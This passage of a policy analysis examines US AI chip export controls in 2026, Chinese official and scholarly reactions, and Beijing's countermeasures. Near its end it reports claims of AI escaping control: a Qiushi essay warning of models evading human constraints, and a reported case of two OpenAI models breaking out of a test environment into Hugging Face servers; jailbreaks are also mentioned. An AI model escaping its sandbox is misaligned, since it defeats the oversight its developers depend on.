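Midterm elections could affect the controls by tempting officials to look tough before the vote and by changing who sits in Congress. There is little sign of the first effect. The remote access rule came out almost two weeks after the election on November 3, 2026, too late to influence voters.

The effect on the bills is mostly one of timing. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed lapses. Sponsors would then have to start again in a Congress with new members, so they have a strong reason to use this defense bill. The party balance matters less than usual, because the OVERWATCH Act's first six Senate sponsors were three Republicans and three Democrats. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so opponents of chip sales will still need votes from both parties in the next Congress.

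Party control matters more for investigations, because the majority chairs the committees and largely decides which witnesses they call. But the parties are in unusually close agreement here too. Scott, a Republican, told the hearing that the committee was "of one mind" on this subject.

### What could a law fix?

A law would be harder to reverse than an agency rule. BIS undid the Affiliates Rule in six weeks without asking for comments. A statutory ban on Blackwell sales would change little at first, but Trump could no longer offer Blackwell to Xi without going back to Congress. The ban's 18-month limit weakens this constraint considerably. If Trump signs the bill in December 2026, the ban will end around June 2028, about seven months before he leaves office. The House version of January 2026 would have frozen its technical thresholds for at least two years, which Khawam expected to cover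 most of the rest of Trump's term.

Congress can also give BIS powers it may not have. The Remote Access Security Act would close the apparent gap in the November rule for chips rented inside the United States. A statute could settle whether letting a foreigner use a hosted model counts as an export.

A third benefit of regularly notifying Congress is that it would reveal chip approvals before the chips were exported. License applications are confidential, and the public learned how many AI chips BIS had approved for China only when a House committee disclosed the number. The requirement would be modeled on the Arms Export Control Act, which has required the president to notify Congress of major weapons sales since the 1970s. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions to block such sales, but none has stopped one, chiefly because the president can veto them. Khawam argues that Congress's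 real influence comes earlier, when the State Department informally consults the committees and usually holds back a sale if a senior member objects. The Commerce Department might not defer to members in the same way on chips.

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and presidents control exports only because Congress has delegated that power to them. Some critics say the OVERWATCH Act would intrude on the president's power over foreign affairs, but this makes their objection weak. Congress has taken such decisions back before. In the defense bill for fiscal 1999, it reclassified commercial satellites as defense articles and moved their licensing from the Commerce Department to the State Department, out of concern about technology reaching China.

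The satellite law also shows the drawback of a control that only Congress can loosen. American manufacturers complained for years that it drove foreign customers to European rivals, but Congress did not let the president relax it until the defense bill for fiscal 2013.

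## How do Chinese officials and scholars interpret the controls?

Chinese officials describe the controls as an attempt to hold back China's technology industry in the name of national security. Their actions suggest they also expect Washington to trade some of them away. Commentators say that the United States sells China older chips to keep it dependent, and that no country should build on chips or models that Washington can withdraw. Few people in China defend the controls in print, but some scholars want to work with the United States on the dangers of AI despite the dispute.

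### How much weight each source deserves

Statements by the commerce and foreign ministries are the best evidence of what Beijing demands. Officials write them largely in stock phrases, so a change of wording matters more than an angry tone. A promise of "necessary measures" commits the government to very little, while "countermeasures" is a more definite threat. The statements are also bargaining moves, since a government about to negotiate has good reason to sound more offended and less interested in American chips than it is.

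*Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, explains the party's thinking to its officials. It is a better guide than a press briefing to what the party wants its members to believe, though it seldom discusses particular measures. Its website also runs lighter commentaries, which carry less authority. Opinion pieces by academics in newspapers such as the *Global Times* and *China Daily* show which views the government tolerates or likes, but they don't commit it to anything.

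Scholars at think tanks that hold regular talks with Americans tend to be franker about shared problems, though they write partly for those Americans. Private remarks may be even more candid, but they usually reach the public secondhand. For example, the claim that officials in Beijing blame the November curbs on divisions in Washington comes from an economist at a French bank.

### The ministries' statements

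Both ministries responded on November 17, 2026, the day after BIS released its remote access rule and two days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The Chinese commerce ministry (2026) accused Washington of abusing export controls and interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies. It said the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two heads of state and disrupted the global semiconductor supply chain. The ministry asked the United States to return to consultation and threatened countermeasures if it refused.

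The ministry mainly objected that Washington had stretched the concept of national security beyond its proper scope. The Chinese verb for this, *fanhua*, is common in such statements. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) translates it as "generalized", which loses some of its force.

Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Long-arm jurisdiction is Beijing's usual term for one country applying its laws in another. Guo promised only "necessary measures", a weaker threat than the one made by the commerce ministry, which runs China's own export controls.

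Chinese readers could also learn Washington's reason for tightening the controls. *China's Commerce Ministry Responds to US Tightening of AI Chip Export Controls* (2026), from the Chinese service of the Russian news agency Sputnik, explained that the United States wanted to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing limits.

The complaint about jurisdiction has some merit. Under the rule, a Malaysian data center may need US permission to serve a Chinese customer, even if neither has an office in the United States. BIS can reply that it regulates American technology, which foreign companies are free not to buy. Beijing is in a poor position to object in principle, since it claimed similar jurisdiction abroad in the rare earth rules it announced in October 2025 and later suspended.

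The appeal to the two leaders is harder to assess, because neither ministry said which promise the rule had broken. *AI Development, Application and Governance in China and the United States* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) says in its introduction that Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments when they met in Beijing in May. That agreement doesn't rule out new chip controls, but the appeal may have been aimed at Trump. If the rule departed from an understanding between the leaders, he could overrule his officials and present that as keeping his word to Xi.

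On October 20, the commerce ministry had also urged Washington to honor the leaders' consensus and "make good use of the China-U.S. AI dialogue mechanism", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The appeal came after Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using AI products and services from Chinese companies. A ministry spokesperson called the order discriminatory and said Chinese companies provide safe services and obey local law wherever they operate. The ministry also condemned recent American sanctions over alleged theft of trade secrets.

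The October order was a purchasing rule, not an export control, and the US has a stronger case for it. A government may reasonably decide whose software handles its own documents, and Beijing itself bars most foreign chatbots from the mainland. The ministry nevertheless used almost the same language about both measures, so it is hard to tell from its statements which one worries Beijing more.

On July 23, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about the White House's accusation that the Chinese developer Moonshot had copied an Anthropic model. Spokesperson Lin Jian attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance and its policy of sharing, and objected to turning technology into a political tool. His reply, as quoted in National Business Daily's *White House Official Accuses Moonshot AI of Copying an American Model* (2026), did not address the question about copying. The commerce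 ministry later issued a denial.

### Containment under the name of security

Those who see the controls as containment point mostly to how far they have spread. Washington began by restricting the most powerful chips sold to China, then added Chinese subsidiaries abroad, foreign customers of two AI models and, in November, rented computing power. The day after BIS released the November rule, a WeChat commentary account published Xinzhi Guanchasuo's *China Must Not Build Its AI Industry into Nvidia's Overseas Customer* (2026), which argued that the United States now wants to control who uses a chip as well as who buys it. The argument is that Washington would not need to restrict companies that sell groceries or make videos if the only danger were the Chinese army.

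American officials reply that nobody can separate civilian from military uses, because a civilian company can pass a trained model to the army. They can also argue that the US is not determined to stop China's development, since BIS exempted commercial recommender systems from the November rule and approved nearly 900,000 AI chips for China in six months.

The Chinese reading is more convincing about Washington's motives than about how far the policy goes. In 2025 the Commerce Department spoke of maintaining "global AI dominance", and a country can't stay dominant unless its rivals stay behind. But Beijing also sees AI as more than an ordinary civilian industry. *Accurately Grasping the Frontier and Competitive Landscape of AI* (Yu Xiaohui, 2026), a *Qiushi* article by the head of a government research academy for information technology, quotes Xi's description of faster AI development as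 a strategic question for China. American officials who call AI strategic therefore see it much as Xi does.

### Controls as bargaining chips

Chinese officials don't usually say in public that the United States would trade the controls for concessions, since that would invite Washington to demand more. They object when the United States "instrumentalizes" technology, as Lin did in July, but in November they matched BIS's extension of the Affiliates Rule suspension by extending a suspension of their own.

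If a control can be traded away, Beijing has less reason to accept it as permanent and more reason to build up measures of its own to trade. It also has a reason to turn down the first offer. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations interpreted China's refusal of H200 chips as this kind of negotiating tactic.

The best American reply is that Washington has kept its most important restriction. Even after Trump met Xi three times in 2026, BIS still presumes that it will refuse licenses to sell Blackwell chips to China. Beijing has bargained successfully over lesser controls and older chips, but so far not over the best chips.

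### Sales as a way to keep China dependent

American officials have encouraged Chinese suspicion that relaxed sales are a trap. Lutnick has argued openly for keeping Chinese buyers on American chips, as has Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

Xinzhi Guanchasuo applies the same concern to rented chips. It admits that renting chips abroad worked well commercially, but thinks Chinese companies wrongly concluded that renting enough of them could make up for the shortage at home. It argues that Washington's power over a chip comes from the technology inside it, so renting from a local owner in Malaysia doesn't protect Chinese companies. In its view, no essential part of China's AI industry should depend on American approval.

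Xinzhi Guanchasuo is more candid than most nationalist writing about how hard it would be to replace Nvidia's chips. It concedes that Nvidia's advantage in training large models is much greater than a comparison of single chips suggests, because training requires thousands of chips that exchange data quickly, recover from faults and run on mature software. It proposes moving easier work, such as adapting finished models and answering users, to Chinese chips first.

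The offer to sell China the H200 drew a more triumphant reaction. On July 13 the nationalist news site Guancha published Liu Bai's (2026) *Trump Thought China Would Still Buy*, whose headline gives China's answer as "thanks, but no need". Liu recalls that Lutnick told Congress in April that China had not bought a single H200, because Beijing wanted investment to go to its own industry. He also quotes Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, who said that America's "small yard, high fence" cannot stop Chinese innovation. American officials introduced the phrase to describe strict controls on a small number of technologies.

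The headline's punch line comes from an American opinion piece in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, which Liu summarizes at length. Chinese media often quote American critics of the controls because an American who calls the policy a failure is more persuasive than a Chinese official who does. But editors choose which critics to quote, so the articles show only that some Americans agree with Beijing.

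The Hill's main evidence was Lingsheng, a Chinese supercomputer built from domestic parts that took first place in the world ranking in June. This was impressive, but it proves little about AI chips, because the machine uses only general-purpose processors, while companies train most large models on specialized chips such as the H200. The Chinese government refused the H200s, but many Chinese companies would probably have accepted them. Several large internet companies took delivery of H200s in the autumn, and hundreds of thousands more were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission.

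Americans who favor sales can reply that no one is forced to depend on American chips, since a Chinese company can buy H200s now and switch to Huawei chips later. Those who oppose sales think the chips will help China catch up. Beijing seems to take seriously both the risk of dependence and the chance to catch up. It has let in some H200s, which brings quick gains, while keeping most of the market for domestic suppliers.

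### Are American chips safe to use?

Chinese officials have also questioned whether the chips are secure. In July 2025, soon after Washington let H20 sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors", hidden features that could let an outsider track the chip or switch it off. Nvidia denied that its chips have any. No public evidence has shown a backdoor in the H20, and the accusation suited the Chinese government, which wanted companies to buy Chinese chips.

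The suspicion is more plausible for future chips. The Chip Security Act, now part of the US defense bill, would make companies track their chips to combat smuggling. A tool that reports a chip's location doesn't have to be able to read the chip's data or shut it down, but a Chinese buyer would have to trust the manufacturer that it can't. Even a secure chip needs software updates and spare parts, which the US government could also cut off.

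### Reactions to the June order on models

The order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had little effect on Chinese users, because Anthropic had already barred them. The state broadcaster CCTV reported the order soberly. Its account, carried in National Business Daily's *US Reportedly Bars Foreigners from Anthropic's Latest AI Models* (2026), included Anthropic's view that a government may block unsafe models but should do so through a fair and transparent process. Commentators and academics were more outspoken and mostly treated the order as a warning to other countries.

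In *The US Ban on Exporting Its Most Advanced Models Is an "AI Enclosure Movement"* (2026), Du Hengfeng, a commentator at National Business Daily, compares Washington to the landlords who once fenced off common land for themselves. He points out that Mythos found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that experts had missed for 27 years. He argues that a country with sole access to such a tool can protect its own networks and attack everyone else's. He concludes that other countries urgently need to be able to build every part of a large model themselves.

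Du's argument depends partly on the doubtful claim that the Pentagon and other American agencies kept full use of the models. Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* that Anthropic announced it was disabling both models "for all our customers". But the order restricted only foreigners, and two weeks later Lutnick restored Mythos 5 to selected American organizations first, so Du was right about whom the order favored.

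American officials would say that they feared the same kind of attack, with foreign spies using Mythos against American networks. They also lifted the order after 18 days, which suggests that they didn't plan to restrict the technology permanently. Still, whatever the motive, a foreign hospital or bank has reason to worry about a supplier whose service can stop for 18 days without notice.

*Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), by Yao Xu and Guo Borui of Fudan University in Shanghai, focuses more on Anthropic. The day before the order, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for compulsory testing of powerful models, tighter chip controls and a coalition of democracies to lead in AI. Yao and Guo argue that these proposals also served Anthropic's interests. The company already pays for extensive testing, so a legal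 requirement would burden its smaller competitors more. Support for export controls might also repair its relations with the Trump administration.

Then the administration used an export control against Anthropic itself. Yao and Guo conclude from this that a company that relies too heavily on state power may be "caught up in regulatory expansion". Their account of Amodei's motives is only partly convincing, because a company whose main aim was to please the administration would probably not have defied the Pentagon in February.

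Wang Dong and Zhang Xueyu (2026) took the broadest view. In *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, a China Daily article, they likened the order to Cold War tactics and called it "both naive and futile" to restrict AI with outdated export controls. The practical part of their criticism holds up well, since Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans and had to shut everyone out.

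Zhang Xi, a professor of cybersecurity at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, took Washington's fears more seriously. He told the Chinese magazine Science & Technology Review that a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, could make it easier to carry out attacks with chemical, biological or nuclear materials. He noted that an American soldier had consulted ChatGPT about explosives before a bombing outside a Trump hotel. The magazine's feature, *When AI Models Are Put on Pause* (2026), accepts that limits on access can slow the spread of attack techniques. But it warns that they bind only people who obey the rules, which could leave defenders worse equipped than attackers. It recommends that China build independent models and better safety systems at the same time.

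### Weakness, a trap or division?

Chinese writers disagree about why Washington has changed course on the controls, and each explanation suggests a different response. If the United States relaxes its controls because they have failed, China can wait for a better offer. If it relaxes them to create dependence, China should take as few chips as possible. If the changes reflect disagreement among US officials, China should cultivate the ones who want a deal.

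Liu Bai's article illustrates the first explanation. He writes that American pressure has only made Chinese technology stronger, so he sees the H200 offer as a late admission of failure. This view fits poorly with what happened in November, when the administration tightened the rules on remote access days before a summit. A government that felt weak would probably not have done so at that moment.

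The idea of a trap fits the H20 better. A company that had designed a data center around the chip would have learned from the three-month ban in 2025 that permission to buy it could end without warning. But this was not necessarily deliberate, because American officials who wanted Chinese companies to depend on Nvidia would have done better to supply them steadily.

In *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, an essay published in September, Zhou Li (2026) sees "deep contradictions" within the US government over who controls AI. He notes that the US military reportedly used generative AI to help choose targets in operations against Iran, while the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Garcia Herrero's report suggests that officials in Beijing think similarly, which would explain why they keep appealing directly to Trump rather than to his departments.

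Wang Yong, who directs the Center for American Studies at Peking University, thinks the policy's aims are the problem. His example in Global Times' *Restricting China, but America Ends Up Choking America* (2026) is the South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix. Its subsidiary Solidigm plans to spend about $45 billion on two memory-chip plants in New York State, and SK Hynix wants to help pay for them by increasing output at its plant in Dalian, China. SK Hynix needs American equipment to expand the Dalian plant, and Washington has been slow to license that equipment. Wang argues that the United States may lose the New York plants by holding back the one in Dalian.

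SK Hynix has an interest in linking the two projects, and Washington could approve one license without changing its policy. But Wang is right on the wider point that companies can't plan around rules that keep changing and approvals that take months, and subsidies may not make up for the uncertainty. He also warns that American companies will face similar trouble with their own supplies as China improves its export controls. This weakens any claim that China would be the more reliable partner.

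The American evidence supports Zhou and Wang better than it supports theories of weakness or a trap. State and Commerce argued over the H200 licenses for weeks, Treasury and White House staff wrote a rule that BIS issued, and the June order began with a telephone call from Amazon. Chinese observers who see a single strategy behind these decisions probably overestimate how coordinated Washington is. But a divided supplier is at least as risky as a cunning one, so nearly every Chinese interpretation ends with advice to build more at home.

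### Scholars who want cooperation

Some scholars object less to the controls than to letting rivalry govern everything else. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, complained before the May summit that discussion of Trump's visit centered on tariffs, trade and semiconductors. She wanted AI safety on the agenda as well. Her colleague Sun Chenghao, writing in the same collection as Xiao, considers how China and the United States could expand their cooperation on AI.

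Their center has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019. In Munich in February 2026, the two sides discussed how terrorists and criminal gangs might misuse AI, the subject of Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), *Misuse of AI by Non-State Actors and Its Impact on International Security*. The topic was a sensible choice because neither government wants a terrorist group to get help with a biological weapon, and they can exchange warnings about that without agreeing on who may buy which chips.

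In *Beyond the Nuclear Analogy Trap* (2025), Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University question the usual comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. They argue that AI differs from nuclear technology in its nature and in how it affects the world. They also think that a Cold War frame focuses on two powers and overlooks everyone else. Their criticism applies to American hawks and to Chinese writers who see every American rule as part of a new Cold War.

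China Daily's *Chinese AI expert urges focus on global impact over AI rivalry* (2026) reports that Wang Jian, a computer scientist and member of China's top political advisory body, would rather people ask which country's AI contributes more to the world than which country is winning. He believes China can do well by that measure because its developers share their models openly, so his proposal is not entirely neutral.

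Zeng Yi, a prominent researcher on AI ethics, told the People's Daily (2026), the party's main newspaper, that one country might create the first superintelligence alone, but that making it safe for everyone requires global cooperation. He called for an international body with the power to act and said it was better to slow down a little than to rush into disaster. Zeng mainly criticizes advanced countries that are racing ahead, but his advice is also in some tension with Xi's instruction to speed up AI development, which makes its publication in the People's Daily notable.

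Scholars who favor cooperation don't necessarily accept the controls. Wang Dong, who called the June order naive, also co-wrote Jia and Wang (2026), *Governing AI before it governs us*, which argues for governing AI globally. He considers these positions consistent because he thinks export controls divide the countries that need to cooperate.

### The *Qiushi* essay on loss of control

*How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), an essay signed Qing Yuan in the November 16 issue of *Qiushi*, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan writes that during an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid self-improvement, AI could develop unintended goals and might even threaten human survival. The essay adds that no country can manage such risks alone.

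The essay links American controls to this danger only indirectly, in a later passage on why international governance works badly. There Qing Yuan accuses "certain countries", plainly meaning the United States, of treating AI too broadly as a security matter and repeatedly imposing unilateral export controls. Qing Yuan argues that these actions have lowered trust between the major powers, making it hard for them to cooperate on military AI, the sharing of open models and risk assessment. On this account, the controls make the danger worse by weakening the cooperation needed to contain it.

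Readers can easily miss even this connection, because on November 27 Qiushi's website republished parts of the essay as two separate articles. *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026) includes the warning about survival but doesn't mention export controls. The complaint about the controls is in *What Are the Shortcomings of the Global AI Governance System?* (2026). The essay went online on the morning of November 16 in Beijing, before BIS released the remote access rule in Washington, so it wasn't a response to that rule.

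The argument about trust is plausible, but *Qiushi* overstates it. Washington and Moscow negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while the West kept strict controls on technology exports to the Soviet Union. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to an AI dialogue with most of the chip controls still in force. American officials could add that Beijing can discuss the loss of control over AI without waiting for better terms on chips. A government that makes safety talks conditional on those terms is also using safety as leverage.

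Qing Yuan doesn't go that far. The essay recommends that countries start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. This is cautious diplomacy, but an odd response to a threat to human survival, because it leaves the most urgent subject until later.

An earlier commentary on the *Qiushi* website, Zhong Yan's *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (2026), blamed the United States more directly for loss of control over AI. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Zhong cited this as proof that America's market-led approach pays too little attention to safety. Zhong also objected to countries stretching the idea of national security too far in AI.

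Zhong thus accuses Washington of both neglecting and overemphasizing *anquan*, a Chinese word that means both "safety" and "security". The two complaints are compatible, because a government can neglect the dangers of its own companies' models while exaggerating the danger of foreign customers. The June order makes the charge harder to sustain, however, because the Commerce Department acted out of fear that an American company's safeguards had failed, and Chinese commentators condemned the order for restricting access to the technology.

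## What has the Chinese government done in response?

The Chinese government has kept most American AI chips off the mainland, even the ones Washington was willing to sell, and has spent heavily on replacing them. It has also opened an antitrust case against Nvidia and restricted exports of rare earths and other materials that American manufacturers need. In November 2026 it threatened countermeasures over BIS's remote access rule, but none had become public by early December.

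### How Beijing stopped sales of the H20

The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025, over possible backdoors in the H20 chip. The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted advanced chips to carry tracking functions. It also cited unnamed American experts who had said that Nvidia already knew how to locate its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied the charge and said a few days later that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers.

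Officials soon began asking large internet companies why they needed H20s when they could buy Chinese chips. Beijing had in effect blocked H20 sales by about August, according to a Reuters story in The Standard (*China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*). In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia designed for China.

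Chinese officials often give such instructions in a meeting or a telephone call, a practice known as window guidance. There is no published rule to challenge, and officials can drop the instruction without admitting a change of policy. BIS's "is informed" letters are also private, but they put a legal requirement in writing. Beijing can also act more formally. In May 2023 the same regulator announced that products from Micron, an American memory-chip maker, had failed a security review, and barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying them.

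The government has the most control over data centers it helps fund. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had required new data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel orders for them, while officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along.

### The H200 needs two permits

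When Trump allowed sales of the H200 in December 2025, Chinese companies ordered more than two million of the chips at about $27,000 each, according to The Standard. The orders would have cost around $54 billion, and Nvidia had only 700,000 chips in stock. But Chinese buyers need their own government's permission as well as an American license.

Early in January, officials asked some companies to pause their orders for Nvidia's H200 chip. Nusca (2026), in *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders*, took this as a sign that Beijing would soon require them to buy Chinese chips. On January 13, the day BIS announced its new policy on the H200, Chinese officials told technology companies not to buy the chip unless necessary. That week, customs authorities told the agents who clear imports that H200s could not enter the country. One person briefed on the matter told Reuters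 the wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now". The Standard reports that officials gave no reasons and were discussing exemptions for universities and research.

Two weeks later Beijing made a large exception, approving purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was visiting China, according to The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200*. Officials were still deciding on the conditions, and one source said the conditions were so restrictive that the companies had not yet placed orders. Beijing had earlier discussed requiring buyers to purchase Chinese chips in a set ratio to H200s.

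Hardly any chips arrived in the next six months. In July, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy a limited number. Each company had to say how many chips it wanted and why, and the total might be under 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). That would be less than half of what Beijing had approved for three companies in January.

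ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips in the summer. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which relies on the Financial Times, says that China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, must approve every purchase. It also says that Beijing, rather than Washington, wanted companies to keep most of their licensed chips off the mainland and steered the companies toward Hong Kong. Hong Kong doesn't have enough spare electricity to run the chips. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so the 600,000 that had piled up there by November would need up to 420 megawatts, not counting cooling.

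AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes the stockpile to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology. Nvidia has since stopped shipping licensed chips to China, but Beijing could still let in those already in Hong Kong. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China, so moving the chips to the same approved buyer on the mainland would probably not need a new American license.

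### Money and guaranteed customers

China began subsidizing its chip industry long before the AI controls. It does this mainly through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, which buys stakes in chipmakers and their suppliers. The government and state-owned companies set up the first phase in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan and the second in 2019 with about 204 billion. The third phase, in May 2024, had 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), slightly more than the first two together. A separate fund for AI followed in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan.

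Other help comes through taxes, electricity prices and purchasing rules:

- **Chip plants.** Since 2020 the most advanced plants have been able to go without paying corporate income tax for up to ten years.
- **Data centers.** In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several provinces had cut power bills by as much as half for large data centers that use Chinese chips. This helps to offset a weakness of those chips, which use more electricity for the same work.
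- **Government purchases.** Since January 2026 public buyers have had to treat a bid for products made in China as if it were 20 percent cheaper. A Chinese server offered at 110,000 yuan counts as 88,000 and beats a foreign one at 100,000.
- **Chipmaking tools.** In December 2025 Reuters reported that officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers. They made allowances for advanced lines, where Chinese tools were not yet good enough.

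The tool requirement is unusual because it puts Chinese chipmakers at a disadvantage to help their suppliers. A plant might produce more chips next year with foreign machines, but the government has accepted some delay so that Chinese toolmakers get orders and gain experience fixing their machines in a working plant.

Keeping out the H200 may help the Chinese chip industry more than any of these subsidies. The H200 orders Chinese companies placed in late 2025 were worth more than the whole third phase of the Big Fund. If a third of that money goes to Chinese suppliers instead, they get $18 billion from customers who will also test their chips and report the faults. Meanwhile, the internet companies have to use worse chips or wait for better ones.

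### The antitrust case

China's market regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, began investigating Nvidia on December 9, 2024, a week after BIS tightened its chip controls. The case concerns Nvidia's purchase, for about $7 billion, of the networking equipment maker Mellanox. China approved the deal in 2020 on the condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. On September 15, 2025, the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's antitrust law.

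The announcement was short and did not say what Nvidia had done wrong. If the complaint is that Nvidia stopped supplying its best products, Nvidia broke its promise to China by obeying American law. Chinese law allows fines of up to 10 percent of a company's sales in the previous year. Nvidia had reported about $17 billion in sales to China in its latest fiscal year, so a fine based on those sales could have reached about $1.7 billion.

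The timing suggests that Beijing wanted leverage. The finding came out during US-China trade talks in Madrid, five years after the Mellanox deal closed. After Trump and Xi agreed on a truce that autumn, the White House said China would end its investigations of American chip companies. The regulator may have had a genuine complaint, but a case that a government offers to drop in a trade deal is at least partly a bargaining tool.

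### Rare earths and other materials

Beijing has much more leverage over materials than over chips. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets used in electric motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. It also dominates production of gallium and germanium, which manufacturers use in some specialized chips and night-vision equipment.

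China began to require export licenses for gallium and germanium in August 2023. In December 2024 it banned exports of both to the United States, along with antimony, a metal used in ammunition and batteries. In April 2025 it required licenses for seven rare earths and magnets made from them. Exporters could not get licenses fast enough, and within weeks Ford had to close a factory in Chicago for lack of magnets.

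The rules that Beijing announced on October 9, 2025 went much further and borrowed several American methods. A company outside China would have needed a Chinese license to sell a product to another country if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the product's value, or $10 of a $10,000 machine. The ordinary American rule sets the threshold for foreign goods at 25 percent. Beijing also planned to review exports case by case if the buyer would use them to make advanced chips or to develop AI with potential military uses. It suspended the October rules under the trade truce before the 0.1 percent threshold took effect, but kept the license requirement from April.

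These measures followed American actions very quickly:

| American action | Chinese response | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| December 2, 2024: BIS tightens its chip controls | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | 1 |
| April 2, 2025: Trump announces tariffs on most countries | Licenses for seven rare earths | 2 |
| September 30, 2025: BIS publishes the Affiliates Rule | Rare earth rules that reach companies abroad | 9 |
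| November 16, 2026: BIS releases the remote access rule | None public by early December | – |

Chinese officials must have prepared the longer rules in advance, since nine days is too short to draft a worldwide licensing system. Beijing seems to keep such measures ready until it has an occasion to use them.

### Why has nothing followed the November rule?

The commerce ministry threatened that China would act "should the US side insist on going its own way", in the translation published by Global Times. The rule took effect two days later, so that condition was met, at least formally.

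Despite the truce, Beijing had retaliated earlier in the year, on August 5, against American restrictions on products ranging from cotton to drones. It tightened controls on exports of drone parts and technology to the United States, effective that day, and opened a national security investigation of imported printers and copiers. It also sanctioned six American organizations for supporting US sanctions over Xinjiang, the region where Washington accuses China of using forced labor. Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026) reports that China would also suspend follow-up factory inspections that its certification bodies had delegated to American ones.

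Beijing had reasons to wait in November. Xi was about to host Trump in Shenzhen, and a new export ban that week would have spoiled the meeting. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* that the trade truce is due to end in January, so Beijing may prefer to raise the rule in the truce negotiations. Data centers that already rent chips to Chinese companies also have until February 17 to get a license, so most of the rule's damage is still to come. Three weeks of silence is longer than usual for Beijing, but it is too early to conclude that the threat was empty.

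### Why refuse chips that Chinese companies want?

Chinese officials have not explained the limits on the H200, so outsiders have to infer their motives from what they let in, who gets it and when. They may want to protect Chinese chipmakers, fear surveillance or a sudden cutoff, or be holding out for concessions. Each motive would lead to somewhat different decisions.

Beijing has roughly followed the pattern expected of a government protecting its chipmakers, with the strictest limits where Chinese chips are good enough. It shut out the H20 once Huawei and others had comparable products, but it made exceptions for companies that train large models to buy the H200, which is far better for that purpose. *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, a comment from MERICS, a Berlin think tank on China, says that smaller companies with less urgent needs are being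 drawn to Chinese suppliers. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw the July purchases as a way to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China keeps aiming for self-sufficiency.

The size of the deliveries fits too. At 40 percent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, 10,000 H200s would take about ten months to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. That many chips is enough for a serious training project but far too few to run ByteDance's AI services, so those services remain a market for Chinese chips.

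Chinese factories can't meet demand now, so the protection matters more for future plants. A chipmaker deciding whether to build a plant needs to know that its customers won't return to Nvidia when the plant opens in three years. Not everyone in the industry agrees with this tradeoff. MERICS quotes Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, as saying that imports of advanced chips can relieve the pressure on AI research.

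Beijing's fear of being cut off from US chips is much more believable than its fear of surveillance, since Washington banned the H20 overnight in April 2025. If surveillance were the main fear, Beijing would judge purchases by how sensitive the buyer's data is. The ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centers fits that, but Beijing also let ByteDance and Tencent, which hold personal data on hundreds of millions of people, each install thousands of H200s. It would hardly have done so if it had found a working backdoor. The fear of a cutoff is hard to distinguish from protectionism, because both would lead Beijing to give Chinese chipmakers more business.

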